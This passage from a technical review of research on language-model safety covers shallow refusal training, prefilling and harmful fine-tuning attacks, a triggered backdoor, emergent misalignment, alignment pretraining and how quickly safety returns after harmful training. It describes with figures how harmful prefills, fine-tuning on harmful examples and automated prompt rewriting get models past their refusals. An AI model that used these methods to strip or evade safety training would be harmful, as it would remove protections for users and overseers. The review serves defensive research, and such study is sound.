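| Backdoor, with the trigger | 80.5% | 83.6% |
| Samsum | 3.8% | 0.6% |

Warmup did not protect the original model against harmful examples, and deepening still helped there. But with warmup, the benefit of deepening against the obedient identity fell from 25.6 points to 7.8, and the benefit against the backdoor disappeared. The backdoor rate was 3.1 points higher in the deepened model, which could be chance. Comparing the two models without warmup would partly measure how much an abrupt start to training affects each one.

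### Holding the first five tokens in place

Qi and colleagues also approached the question from the other side. They left the original model's safety as shallow as it was and restricted how far fine-tuning could move the opening tokens. Their objective for a fine-tuning dataset $D$ was

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right],$$

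where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the restriction at position $t$. The gradient shows more plainly what this does. It equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for each token multiplied by a weight,

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right).$$

At the start of training the two models are identical and every weight is 1. As a target token becomes more likely than it was in the aligned model, its weight falls, and falls faster when $\beta_t$ is larger. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01. With $\beta_t=2$ its weight is 0.02, so learning on that token has almost stopped. With $\beta_t=0.1$ its weight is 0.89, so learning continues nearly as before.

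The main experiment set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. After training on the 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after unrestricted training. With $\beta_t=0.1$ at every position the rate was 86.2%, so the weak restriction on later tokens contributed almost nothing. For Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the main setting lowered the rate from 81.6% to 1.9%. The restricted models could still learn harmless tasks. On Samsum, Llama scored 50.1 out of 100, compared with 51.7 after unrestricted training.

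Limiting how much harmful training can change the first few tokens of a model's responses gives better evidence for shallow safety than the deepening experiment. Harmful training normally gets a model to answer harmful requests by changing those tokens. When it can't change them much, it mostly fails, even though it can change every later token almost freely.

The result is less informative about what happens after those tokens. The harmful response rate is measured on replies that the model starts itself, so a model that still opens with a refusal will look safe however much training has changed the rest. Prefilling the restricted model's replies would not reveal such a change, because the original model already fails that test. The deepened model would be a better subject because its harmful response rate was only 5.2% after restricted training on harmful examples. Testing whether it can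 still switch to a refusal after a 40-token harmful prefill would show whether its deeper safety survived that training or whether the restriction protected only the opening.

The comparison also doesn't include a condition that constrains the later tokens but not the first five. A uniform $\beta_t$ of 0.5 gave a harmful response rate of 7.2%, so protection doesn't require treating the opening tokens differently from the others. Qi and colleagues had a practical reason to treat them differently, because a uniform value of 2 lowered the rate to 0.5% but kept the model from learning. After training on grade-school mathematics, its accuracy on that task fell from 25.5% to 2.1%.

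Warmup also strengthens the protection. Under the main setting, the rate was 4.6% with warmup and 29.1% without it. The restriction only takes effect once the models have begun to differ, so large early steps can break the refusals before then. With warmup but no restriction, the rate was 89.4%, so the protection needs the restriction.

An experimenter could test whether bad examples in a prompt change the opening tokens of a response less than fine-tuning does. At each of the first five token positions, they would compute the KL divergence between the model's output distributions with and without the examples, then compare it with the divergence that fine-tuning causes.

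### Why safety training stops early

Three theoretical accounts argue, for different reasons, that ordinary training methods tend to produce shallow safety. This matters for experiments because depth would be a poor variable to manipulate if shallow safety were an accident of a few training runs.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, traces it to the moment when a reply's harmfulness is settled. Let $\text{Harm}(y)$ be a score from 0 to 1 for a complete reply of $T$ tokens. The conditional expected harm after $t$ tokens is

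$$h_t = \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)\mid y_1,\dots,y_t],$$

the average score over all the ways in which the model might finish. The harm information at position $t$ is

$$I_t=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(h_t\mid y_{<t})\big],$$

which measures how much the choice of that token changes the expected harm. The harm horizon is the smallest number of tokens that settles the score completely. Young proves that the gradient of expected harm is a sum over positions,

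$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Beyond the horizon, $h_t$ is the same whichever token comes next. A constant has zero covariance with anything, so those positions contribute nothing to the gradient.

Suppose a model gives a two-token reply that opens with "Sure" or "Sorry", each with probability 0.5, and that "Sure" always leads to a harm score of 1 and "Sorry" to a score of 0. The expected harm is 0.5 before the reply and either 1 or 0 after the first token, so $I_1=0.25$. The second token doesn't change the expected harm, so $I_2=0$ and the horizon is one token. Training would make "Sure" less likely but would not teach the model what to do after it.

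Now suppose the model can still refuse after "Sure". It continues with "here" 80% of the time, for a harm score of 1, and with "but" 20% of the time, for a score of 0. The expected harm is 0.8 after "Sure" and 0 after "Sorry". This gives $I_1=0.16$ and $I_2=0.5\times0.8\times0.2=0.08$, so the second token does receive a signal at first. But as training makes "Sure" less likely, this signal shrinks. Once the probability of "Sure" is 1%, $I_2=0.01\times0.8\times0.2=0.0016$, a fiftieth of its initial value. If training has hardly changed the second token's probabilities by then, a prefill of "Sure" will still lead to a harmful reply about 80% of the time.

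The second case is more realistic, since a reply that starts badly can still end in a refusal. For this case, Young shows that the squared gradient at a position is at most $I_t$ times a constant that depends on how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its weights. The theorem implies that better optimisation cannot produce deep safety if the objective scores only replies the model writes itself. The objective must also penalise failing to recover from harmful openings, which is roughly what Qi and colleagues added with their 256 examples.

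Young offers proofs but no experiments, and depth is hard to measure because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. An update meant for the first token also shifts the probabilities of later ones, and beyond the horizon these shifts are unrelated to harm. The theory therefore predicts that a safety-trained model can differ from its pretrained version deep into a harmful answer and still be no more likely to stop complying. Experimenters should report how often models recover from prefills alongside $D_k$, because the KL divergence alone could make safety look deeper than it is.

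Lyu and colleagues look for the cause in the pretrained model. Once a reply is under way, a pretrained model can predict fairly well how it continues, whether it is a refusal or a harmful answer, a tendency they call autoregressive consistency. When a model trains on a written refusal, the loss on each token pushes up that token's logit, the score that determines its probability $p$, with a force of $1-p$. The force is 0.95 for "Sorry" if its probability is 0.05, but only 0.01 for a later word in the refusal that already has a probability of 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove that this imbalance lasts through training if the total change to the weights is small enough, whether the model is trained to imitate refusals or trained with direct preference optimisation.

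Their theorem assumes probabilities close to 1 at later positions, but real models have much lower ones. In the two pretrained Llama models they measured, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off at around 0.5. The average force there is still about half what it would be for an unlikely first token. Consistency can therefore explain why safety training affects later tokens less, but probably not why it would barely affect them.

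On this account, harmful training also pushes on each token with the same force of $1-p$. In an ordinary safety-trained model, the later tokens of a harmful answer are already fairly likely once the answer has begun, so training acts mainly on the opening. In a deepened model, those later tokens are unlikely because the model is likely to turn back, so training acts strongly on them too. Harmful training would then have more to undo in a deepened model but could still undo it, which fits the modest fall from 88.9% to 55.2%.

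Lyu and colleagues also tested whether safety can fail in the middle of a reply. They inserted a short harmful passage at a random position in a refusal and let the model continue. After a 25-token passage, the copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on ordinary refusals continued harmfully 76.6% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the copy trained to recover from harmful openings and 2.7% for a copy trained on inserted passages. A reply that opens with a refusal can evidently still become harmful well past the first few tokens.

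In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offer a third account, that safety training does reach later tokens but leaves the learning there incomplete. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so they carry training signals from many terms of the loss to the weights, while the last tokens carry little beyond the signals from their own terms. They look for incomplete learning by counting tokens to which the pretrained model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does.

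That count is a questionable sign of unfinished learning. Token probabilities add up to 1, so whenever two models disagree, each must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. The count was higher at the start of replies to harmful requests (about 45) than later on (about 35), even though safety training had changed the start most. Most of the counted tokens were punctuation and formatting.

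Their intervention is more persuasive. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, they lowered the scores of these tokens in proportion to how much more the pretrained model favoured them, which exaggerated whatever safety training had changed. Harmful continuations of a 4-token prefill fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. If training had made no safety-related change after the fourth token, exaggerating its effects should not have helped. The result therefore suggests that the signal at later positions is weak rather than absent.

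Bach and colleagues then trained four models to suppress the same tokens permanently, and tested them with prefills and after harmless fine-tuning. Harmful continuations of prefills fell by 48% to 98%, and harmfulness after fine-tuning fell by 44% to 79%. The reduction was larger for prefills in every model, though in Qwen-2.5-7B the two were nearly the same. This is the same ordering as in the Llama-2 results, even though safety was deepened in a different way and the training data contained nothing harmful.

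An experimenter could distinguish between the accounts by using requests whose answers become harmful only near the end. Young predicts that reinforcement learning would change the late tokens in these answers, because those tokens determine whether the answer is harmful. Bach and colleagues predict a weak signal at late positions regardless of whether the tokens there determine harm. For Lyu and colleagues, the result would depend on how well the pretrained model can predict the late tokens.

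### Longer prefills and further training

The deepened Llama model was trained to recover from at most 100 harmful tokens. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested longer prefills. They used a fine-tuned GPT model to write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, prefilled other models' responses with the first part of each answer, and checked the next 50 tokens for typical refusal phrases.

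With a 500-token prefill, the ordinary version of Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on each of four sets of harmful requests. A version whose safety training was deepened with Qi and colleagues' method refused between 47% and 61% of the time. Its training covered only the first 100 tokens, so the model had learned something more general than what to do in those tokens. But it still failed about half the time, and Zhang and colleagues describe the result as an arms race in which a longer prefill defeats each increase in depth.

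Deepening the safety training also didn't protect the model against one kind of hostile prompt. When an automated method rewrote 50 requests to get past the model's refusals, the ordinary Gemma complied with 46 and the deepened one with 47. Experimenters can't assume that deepening protects a model against everything in its prompt just because it protects against prefills.

The deepened Gemma quickly lost its ability to refuse partway through a reply. After 50 updates on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, its refusal rate with a 100-token prefill fell from 90% to 10%. The deepened Llama model gave harmful answers only 2.1% of the time after harmless training on Samsum, but its test began at the first token of the reply, while the Gemma test began a hundred tokens in. Harmless training may leave the opening refusal in place and still remove the later one, since ordinary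 answers never break off halfway to refuse. Fine-tuning attacks can also change behavior beyond the first few tokens, which a restriction on the opening tokens would not prevent and a test that starts there would not detect.

A model can still refuse after a long prefill. Zhang and colleagues interrupted harmful answers by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, then let the model write up to 20 more tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, inserting the marker led the ordinary Gemma to refuse between 79% and 94% of the time, with no change to its weights. Safety training seems to have tied refusal to the start of a turn, wherever it appears, and not only to the first few positions after a request.

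They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise harmful answers from the model's internal activations at the inserted marker. After 1,000 updates of harmless fine-tuning on Gemma, the probe still caught more than 99% of harmful answers with 100-token prefills. After harmful fine-tuning, it caught about 90% in Gemma and nearly all in Llama-2. The activations evidently still encoded that an answer was harmful after the model had stopped acting on that information, as the masking explanation predicts.

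A jailbroken GPT model wrote both the harmful answers used to train the probe and the prefills used in the test, while the harmless answers came from elsewhere. Some of the probe's accuracy could therefore come from recognizing the GPT model's style. Style is unlikely to explain all of it, because the probe also caught nearly all the harmful answers that Gemma and Llama-2 wrote themselves in response to hostile prompts.

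## Changing how much safety training came first

According to the shallow-safety, prompt-only-coverage and masking explanations, safety training causes the susceptibility gap. If any of them is right, the gap should be smaller in a copy of the model that never had safety training. The experiment that deepened Llama's safety could not test this, because both versions of the model had already had Meta's original safety training. A test needs a control model without safety training, and must try both prompting and training on it with the same bad examples and the same test questions.

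### A difference between two gaps

Let $G_{\text{safe}}$ be the susceptibility gap in the safety-trained model and $G_{\text{none}}$ the gap in the control. The difference-in-differences is

$$D = G_{\text{safe}} - G_{\text{none}}.$$

If the two models differ in nothing else, $D$ is the part of the gap that safety training causes. Here is an example with invented figures.

| Model | Bad examples in the prompt | Training on bad examples | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
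|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 40% | 60% | 20 | 0.81 |
| Safety training | 10% | 50% | 40 | 2.20 |

$D$ is 20 points, or 1.39 in log-odds. Half of the 40-point gap would exist without any safety training. The same quantity can be written another way:

$$D = \big(r_{\text{prompt}}^{\text{none}} - r_{\text{prompt}}^{\text{safe}}\big) - \big(r_{\text{train}}^{\text{none}} - r_{\text{train}}^{\text{safe}}\big).$$

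The first bracket is how much safety training protects the model against bad examples in a prompt, which is 30 points here. The second is how much it protects the model against being trained on bad examples, which is 10 points. Writing the two separately is useful because most existing studies have measured only one of them.

Measuring $D$ in percentage points rather than log-odds can change even its sign. Suppose safety training had lowered the log-odds by 2 both when the bad examples were in the prompt and when the model was trained on them. The rates would fall from 40% to 8% in the prompt and from 60% to 17% after training on the examples. $D$ would be −11 points, which would suggest that safety training protects better against training on bad examples than against prompts, even though the protection is equal in log-odds.

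All three explanations based on safety training predict a positive $D$, so a positive result would not favour one of them over the others. A $D$ of zero, with a clear gap in both models, would be evidence against all three. Unequal dose, different updates and the null hypothesis predict a $D$ of zero, unless safety training also changes how a model learns from examples.

The harmful response rate is a poor measure for this test. A model without safety training answers most harmful requests before it has seen any bad examples, so neither prompting nor training with those examples can raise the rate much. The emergent misalignment rate works better in this control because it usually starts near zero and has more room to rise. But it tests the shallow safety explanation less directly, because that explanation is mainly about refusals.

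$D$ is also noisier than any one of its four rates. With 1,000 independent answers for each rate in the table, the 95% margin of error on $D$ is about 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the 50% rate alone. Differences between training runs add more noise.

### Models without refusal training

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* partly controls for earlier safety training by comparing ordinary GPT-4o with a "helpful-only" version that lacked it. OpenAI researchers made the helpful-only model by leaving safety-related requests and refusals out of its later training data, then rewarding it for answering every request. They fine-tuned both models on insecure code and on 6,000-example sets of wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Both became misaligned to a similar degree.

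The helpful-only model scored 7% for misalignment before any fine-tuning, and about half of its bad answers recommended suicide to people who had asked about an ordinary problem. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data could triple the score, but the bad answers stayed in the same few areas. After training on wrong advice, the bad answers spread across the test questions, much as they did in the ordinary GPT-4o. That spread is better evidence of emergent misalignment than the score alone.

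This kind of misalignment therefore doesn't require safety training, but the results can't show whether safety training causes the susceptibility gap, because the experiments never put the bad advice in either model's prompt. The results do make that missing test more informative. If safety training gives almost no protection against this kind of fine-tuning, the second bracket is about zero and $D$ is simply the protection against bad advice in prompts. If the helpful-only model resisted bad advice in its prompt as well as GPT-4o does, safety training would not explain the gap on this measure. Outsiders can't run the test, since OpenAI keeps the helpful-only model for internal evaluations.

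Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers rewarded wrong answers from o3-mini, a reasoning model, and from a helpful-only version of it. Both started with a misalignment score of 0%, but the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers than when it imitates someone else's. This comparison is less controlled than the one with GPT-4o. For most runs, the researchers used the last checkpoint before incoherence passed a threshold, so the two models may have had different amounts of training. The helpful-only o3-mini also still refused some requests.

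Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, used the pretrained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had no post-training, as a control. They fine-tuned copies of it and of its instruction-tuned version on insecure code, and other copies on secure code. The pretrained model became misaligned at a higher rate than the instruction-tuned one, which suggests that post-training gives some protection.

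The size of that protection is uncertain because the pretrained model, which had no post-training to teach it to hold a conversation, answered every question with code after fine-tuning. To get usable answers, Betley and colleagues embedded the questions in a web program, a format that itself raises misalignment in the instruction-tuned model. They also raised the coherence threshold from 50 to 95 to exclude harmless answers that merely contained insecure code, but some cases remained ambiguous, such as a script that displays an invitation to join a cult.

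Their fine-tuned instruction models also show that refusals and emergent misalignment can change independently. Models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned in the same way. Safety training could therefore produce a large $D$ for harmful requests and a small one for unrelated questions, or the reverse.

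### The prompt side

Arora and colleagues studied protection against bad examples in a prompt. In their small models, training on one of five artificial sources stood in for safety training, and examples from the other four stood in for bad examples. They varied the amount of this training a hundredfold. The models' prior shifted abruptly to the favoured source once training passed a threshold, and larger models needed more training to reach it. An experimenter who compares only two amounts of safety training could therefore see no effect if both lie on the same side of such a threshold, or a very large effect if they lie on opposite sides.

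Instruction tuning similarly lowered the prior on unsafe behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. So safety training should give some protection at a given number of examples.

Together with the GPT-4o result, this suggests that $D$ is positive, with some protection against prompts and almost none against narrow fine-tuning. But the evidence for the two brackets comes from different models and different kinds of bad behaviour, so the experiment is still needed to test this.

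### Safety taught during pretraining

Safety training can also start in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on about 550 billion tokens each, and varied only the text about AI. The first model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed the documents that a word filter linked to AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AIs behaving badly in the third model's data and well in the fourth's.

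Each test question described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. The second column shows rates for questions that the researchers had generated no synthetic documents about.

| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
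| Extra good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

All four models then had identical post-training, including 150,000 safety conversations and 26,000 safety preference pairs. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on extra examples of good behaviour. Early differences don't always persist, though, as the model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text.

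Adding the good documents late in pretraining still gave most of the benefit. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of pretraining, the misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2%, close to the 13.2% they got by adding them throughout.

They also tested whether harmless training would move the models back towards their rates from before post-training. A theory called alignment elasticity predicts this, as does a version of masking in which any further training removes a thin control. After 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, the models' rates were still close to those at the end of post-training. Harmless training did weaken refusals in Llama-2 and Gemma, but those experiments measured answers to harmful requests, whereas this one measured choices between two actions. The training here also reused multiple-choice data from pretraining,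 so it may have changed the models unusually little.

But when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on narrow, harmful data (bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice), every model became misaligned on open-ended questions, and no kind of pretraining gave consistently better protection. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports the same pattern, with emergent misalignment rates between 6.6% and 7.3% across three 6.9B models, two alignment-pretrained and one unfiltered.

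This is limited evidence against the idea that training adds a fixed amount to a model's log-odds of misbehaving. If it did, training that took one model from 34% to 70% would take another from 9% to only 31%, so the better-behaved model should still have misbehaved less. The evidence is limited because 34% and 9% are rates on two-choice questions, and the models may have started out much closer together on open-ended ones. Zhang and colleagues did use the same questions before and after narrow fine-tuning. Across questions, the pretrained model's average harmlessness scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the scores after fine-tuning, so they accounted for roughly 9% of the variation.

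The inoculation study also shows how to test whether $D$ is zero. Inoculation prompting means asking for the unwanted behaviour in the prompt during training, so that the model is less likely to show it later without being asked. A strong version cut emergent misalignment to between 0.2% and 0.3% in all three models. The study used an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference between two effects lies within a margin chosen beforehand, here 3 percentage points. Passing this test is evidence that any difference is small, whereas a non-significant result could come from a small sample. The test was easy to pass here because every model began near 7% and ended near zero. An experiment on $D$ would need rates with more room to differ.

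Tice and colleagues did not test the models with the bad advice in their prompts. They have released the models, which accept about 16,000 tokens at once, so anyone can run that test.

### Different ways to teach refusal

The method of safety training may matter as much as its amount. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained each of three pretrained models in three ways. The first was imitation of example answers, and the second added written reasoning about whether a request was safe. The third, ORPO, used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives the harmful response rate, then the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused.

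| Safety training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Example answers | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| Answers with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching to find out which parts of a model produce refusals. They replaced activations from a run on one prompt with those from another and measured how much the tendency to refuse changed. In Llama trained on example answers, the largest effect came from an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, and it worked against refusal. With reasoning added, the largest effect came from a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. ORPO spread the effect over several feed-forward blocks. In Gemma, example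 answers and ORPO both produced evenly spread effects, while in Qwen feed-forward blocks dominated under every method.

These results suggest that the thin control in the masking explanation can be concentrated in a few components in one model and spread across many in another. If a concentrated control is easier to disable, training on harmful examples should work fastest on the models where a few components matter most. Nguyen and colleagues did not fine-tune their nine models on harmful examples or put such examples in prompts.

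The comparison has flaws that would carry over to such a test. ORPO used 11,179 examples and the other methods used 20,000, with a different mix of safety data. Llama trained on example answers refused more than half of the harmless requests, so some of its apparent safety comes from refusing harmful and harmless requests alike. The measurements also vary between runs. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma checkpoint twice, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

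### What else safety training changes

A positive $D$ is evidence about safety only if safety training changed nothing else that affects the two routes, but it usually changes other things too. In Gemma, accuracy on 200 exam questions was about 54% after training on example answers and about 42% after training on answers that included reasoning. Alignment pretraining lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not tell how much of this drop was chance.

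If safety training reduces a model's abilities, the loss could affect how it responds to examples in a prompt more than how it responds to training on them. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken in-context learning, and safety training is largely fine-tuning. A model that has had more safety training might resist bad examples in its prompt just because it makes less use of any examples there. $D$ would then be positive for a reason unrelated to safety. Response style can have a similar effect, because a model that has learned to give short, cautious answers gives the judge less to mark as misaligned.

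One remedy is to compare the two models on the excess gap $E$, the gap for bad examples minus the gap for a harmless trait:

$$E_{\text{safe}} - E_{\text{none}} = \big(2.20 - 1.00\big) - \big(0.81 - 0.20\big) = 0.59.$$

The gaps for bad examples come from the first table, and the gaps for the harmless trait (1.00 and 0.20) are invented. In this case, more than half of the original $D$ of 1.39 reflects a general change in how the model learns.

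Released models are poorly suited to this control because they differ in many ways at once. An instruction-tuned model differs from its pretrained version in conversation format and general helpfulness as well as safety, and the helpful-only GPT-4o had extra training to answer everything. A cleaner design trains several models from one pretrained checkpoint on the same total number of examples, varying the number of safety examples from none to many and filling the rest with harmless conversations. Each amount of safety data needs more than one training run.

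The same design can test prompt-only coverage separately by varying the kind of safety example while keeping the number fixed. One model would be trained to refuse ordinary harmful requests, and the other to refuse after long prompts full of bad answers. Prompt-only coverage predicts that the second model will resist bad examples in its prompt better than the first, but will learn to give bad answers just as easily when trained on such examples.

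## Measuring how easily safety returns after harmful training

Experimenters can also study harmful training by trying to undo it. Several teams have trained a safe model to give harmful answers, then made it safe again by training it on a few refusals, in some cases on a single example. This quick recovery suggests that the harmful training masked the model's safety rather than erasing it, but only if a model that never had safety training would need many more examples to become equally safe.

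### The steps from quick recovery to masking

The argument for masking is that a few safety examples bring the harmful response rate back down but carry too little information to teach a model safety, so the model must have kept most of its safety throughout the harmful training.

The claim about information is the weakest part. Pretraining data contains many refusals, and a pretrained model has probably learned which requests people consider harmful. A few examples might be enough to train it to refuse them. If so, quick recovery would not be evidence of anything about the earlier safety training.

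A model can return to a low harmful response rate without recovering its original behavior. The original model refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones in many settings. A model that refuses everything, or behaves well only on the test questions, can have the same low rate.

The conclusion also leaves unclear what survived. Harmful training could erase everything that safety training added but leave the knowledge of harm that the model gained in pretraining. Training on a few refusals could then restore safe behaviour using that knowledge. This would count as masking, because safety-relevant knowledge survived, but a model that never had safety training would have the same knowledge and might learn just as fast. Comparing the harmfully trained model with such a model therefore tests only whether what safety training added survived.

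### Savings

Savings measure how much cheaper it is to restore safety than to teach it for the first time:

$$S = 1-\frac{n_{\text{restore}}}{n_{\text{never}}}.$$

Here $n_{\text{restore}}$ is the smallest number of safety examples that lowers the damaged model's harmful response rate to a chosen level, and $n_{\text{never}}$ is the smallest number that lowers the rate to the same level in a never-aligned model (one without safety training).

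The idea comes from research on human memory. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he had forgotten them, and measured how much less time he needed to relearn them. Psychologists later used this reduction, called savings, to detect memories that people could not report. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites a 1978 paper on savings for items that people no longer recognised, and a 1988 paper on pictures and words titled "Forgotten but not gone".

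These invented figures show why the speed of recovery is not enough.

| Examples to restore safety | Examples to teach it to a never-aligned model | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 10 | 10 | 0% |
| 10 | 5 | −100% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 90% |

In the first three rows, 10 examples restore safety. In the second row, however, a never-aligned model also needs only 10, so the earlier safety training saved no examples. In the third row, the damaged model needs more examples than a never-aligned model, perhaps because it first has to unlearn a habit of complying. In the last row, recovery is slow, but the damaged model still needs far fewer examples than a never-aligned model.

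Small neural networks have shown all of these patterns except the last. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks trained first on artificial data built from several levels of rules, then on data with some of those rules removed. The networks soon stopped using the deleted rules but lost their internal representations of them only much later. If relearning began between those two points, the networks recovered the deleted higher-level rules much faster than a network with random weights could learn them. Once the representations were gone, only top-level rules still came back faster.

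The rules at the lowest level never showed savings. A new network learned them in very few steps, while a fine-tuned network first had to undo their suppression. Low savings are therefore weak evidence of erasure when the lesson is easy. Refusing harmful requests may be easy to learn, especially if a model can do it by changing only the opening of its replies.

### One safety example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report the most striking recovery. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, then trained them for 10 passes over one safety example. In that example, a user asks how to get round a security system and the assistant briefly refuses. They tested the open models on the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues wrote.

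| Model | Before harmful training | After harmful training | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

GPT-4.1's harmful response rate fell from 96.4% to zero with 10 examples, the smallest number that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. The open models still recovered when the number of harmful examples rose from 100 to 1,000. Training a model to begin with a refusal and then comply anyway did not prevent recovery either. In that condition, Llama-3.1's harmful response rate fell from 96.4% to zero, so the repair must have done more than restore an opening apology.

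The repair drew on more information than one example contains, because the team chose that example from 256 candidates with a procedure that favoured whichever would bring the damaged model closest to the original safe model on harmful requests. This selection probably wasn't decisive, though. When the team tried 14 different single examples on a damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat, even the least effective cut the harmful response rate from 95.2% to 16.4%, and the most effective cut it to 0%.

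A more serious problem for the masking interpretation is that all three open models ended up safer than they were at the start. Mistral originally gave harmful answers to about 78 of the 330 requests, but to only about 54 after the repair. If the safety example had only uncovered the original safety, the number should have returned to about 78. The example evidently taught Mistral to refuse some requests that the original model answered. An experimenter could measure this effect by training a copy of the original Mistral on the same example.

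Zhang and colleagues attribute the quick recovery to the structure of the safety gradient, the change to the weights computed from a safety example. They broke the gradient from one refusal into separate directions and found that the 20 strongest accounted for 86% to 95% of its energy (the sum of its squared components), depending on the model. The main directions also overlapped heavily with those of the average gradient over all 256 candidates, so training on one refusal changes a model in much the same direction as training on hundreds.

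They also prove that, if the loss has this simple structure and meets some standard conditions, the number of training steps needed is at most of order

$$\frac{r\,\ell}{\mu}\,\log\frac{\mathcal{L}_0-\mathcal{L}^*}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $r$ is roughly the number of directions that matter, $\ell$ is an upper limit on how sharply the loss curves, and $\mu$ reflects how steep the loss is away from its minimum. $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the loss before the repair, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible loss, and $\varepsilon$ is the error the experimenter will accept. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, which fits the observation that Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within 10 passes.

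However, the formula doesn't require the model to have been safe before. A model's history can affect the result only through its starting loss and the three constants. Suppose a damaged model starts 2 units above the minimum and a never-aligned model starts 4 units above it, with the same constants and an acceptable error of 0.01. If the actual times follow the formula, their ratio is ln 200 to ln 400, or 5.3 to 6.0, so the savings are only 12%. Large savings would require different constants, and the team measured the structure of the gradient only in models that had already had safety training. Repeating the measurement in a pretrained model would show whether refusing is equally simple for it to learn.

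### Ten examples, then fifty

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, studied recovery from harmless fine-tuning. They first gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training, with either 256 examples (Align-256) or about 10,000 (Align-10k). Both versions then gave no harmful answers on the 330 test requests. Training on 100 harmless examples from the Alpaca dataset raised the Llama versions' harmful response rate to 85.7% for Align-256 and 59.6% for Align-10k.

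Ten safety examples brought the rate back to zero in both model families. After training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. If 10 was close to the minimum for the smaller training set, then fifty times as much damaging data required at most about five times as many safety examples to repair the harm.

The experiment doesn't measure how many examples a never-aligned model needs to become safe. The drop from the 256 examples used to make the model safe to the 10 that restored its safety is 96% (1 − 10/256), but this isn't a reliable measure of savings. The team chose to use 256 examples, and fewer might have worked. Both versions also started from instruction-tuned models that already refused more than 90% of the test requests.

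If models recover because some of their safety survives harmful training, Align-10k, which had about 40 times as much safety training as Align-256, should retain more safety and need fewer examples to recover. But 10 examples were enough for both models, so the test was too coarse to detect a difference. Testing with one, two and five examples would be more informative.

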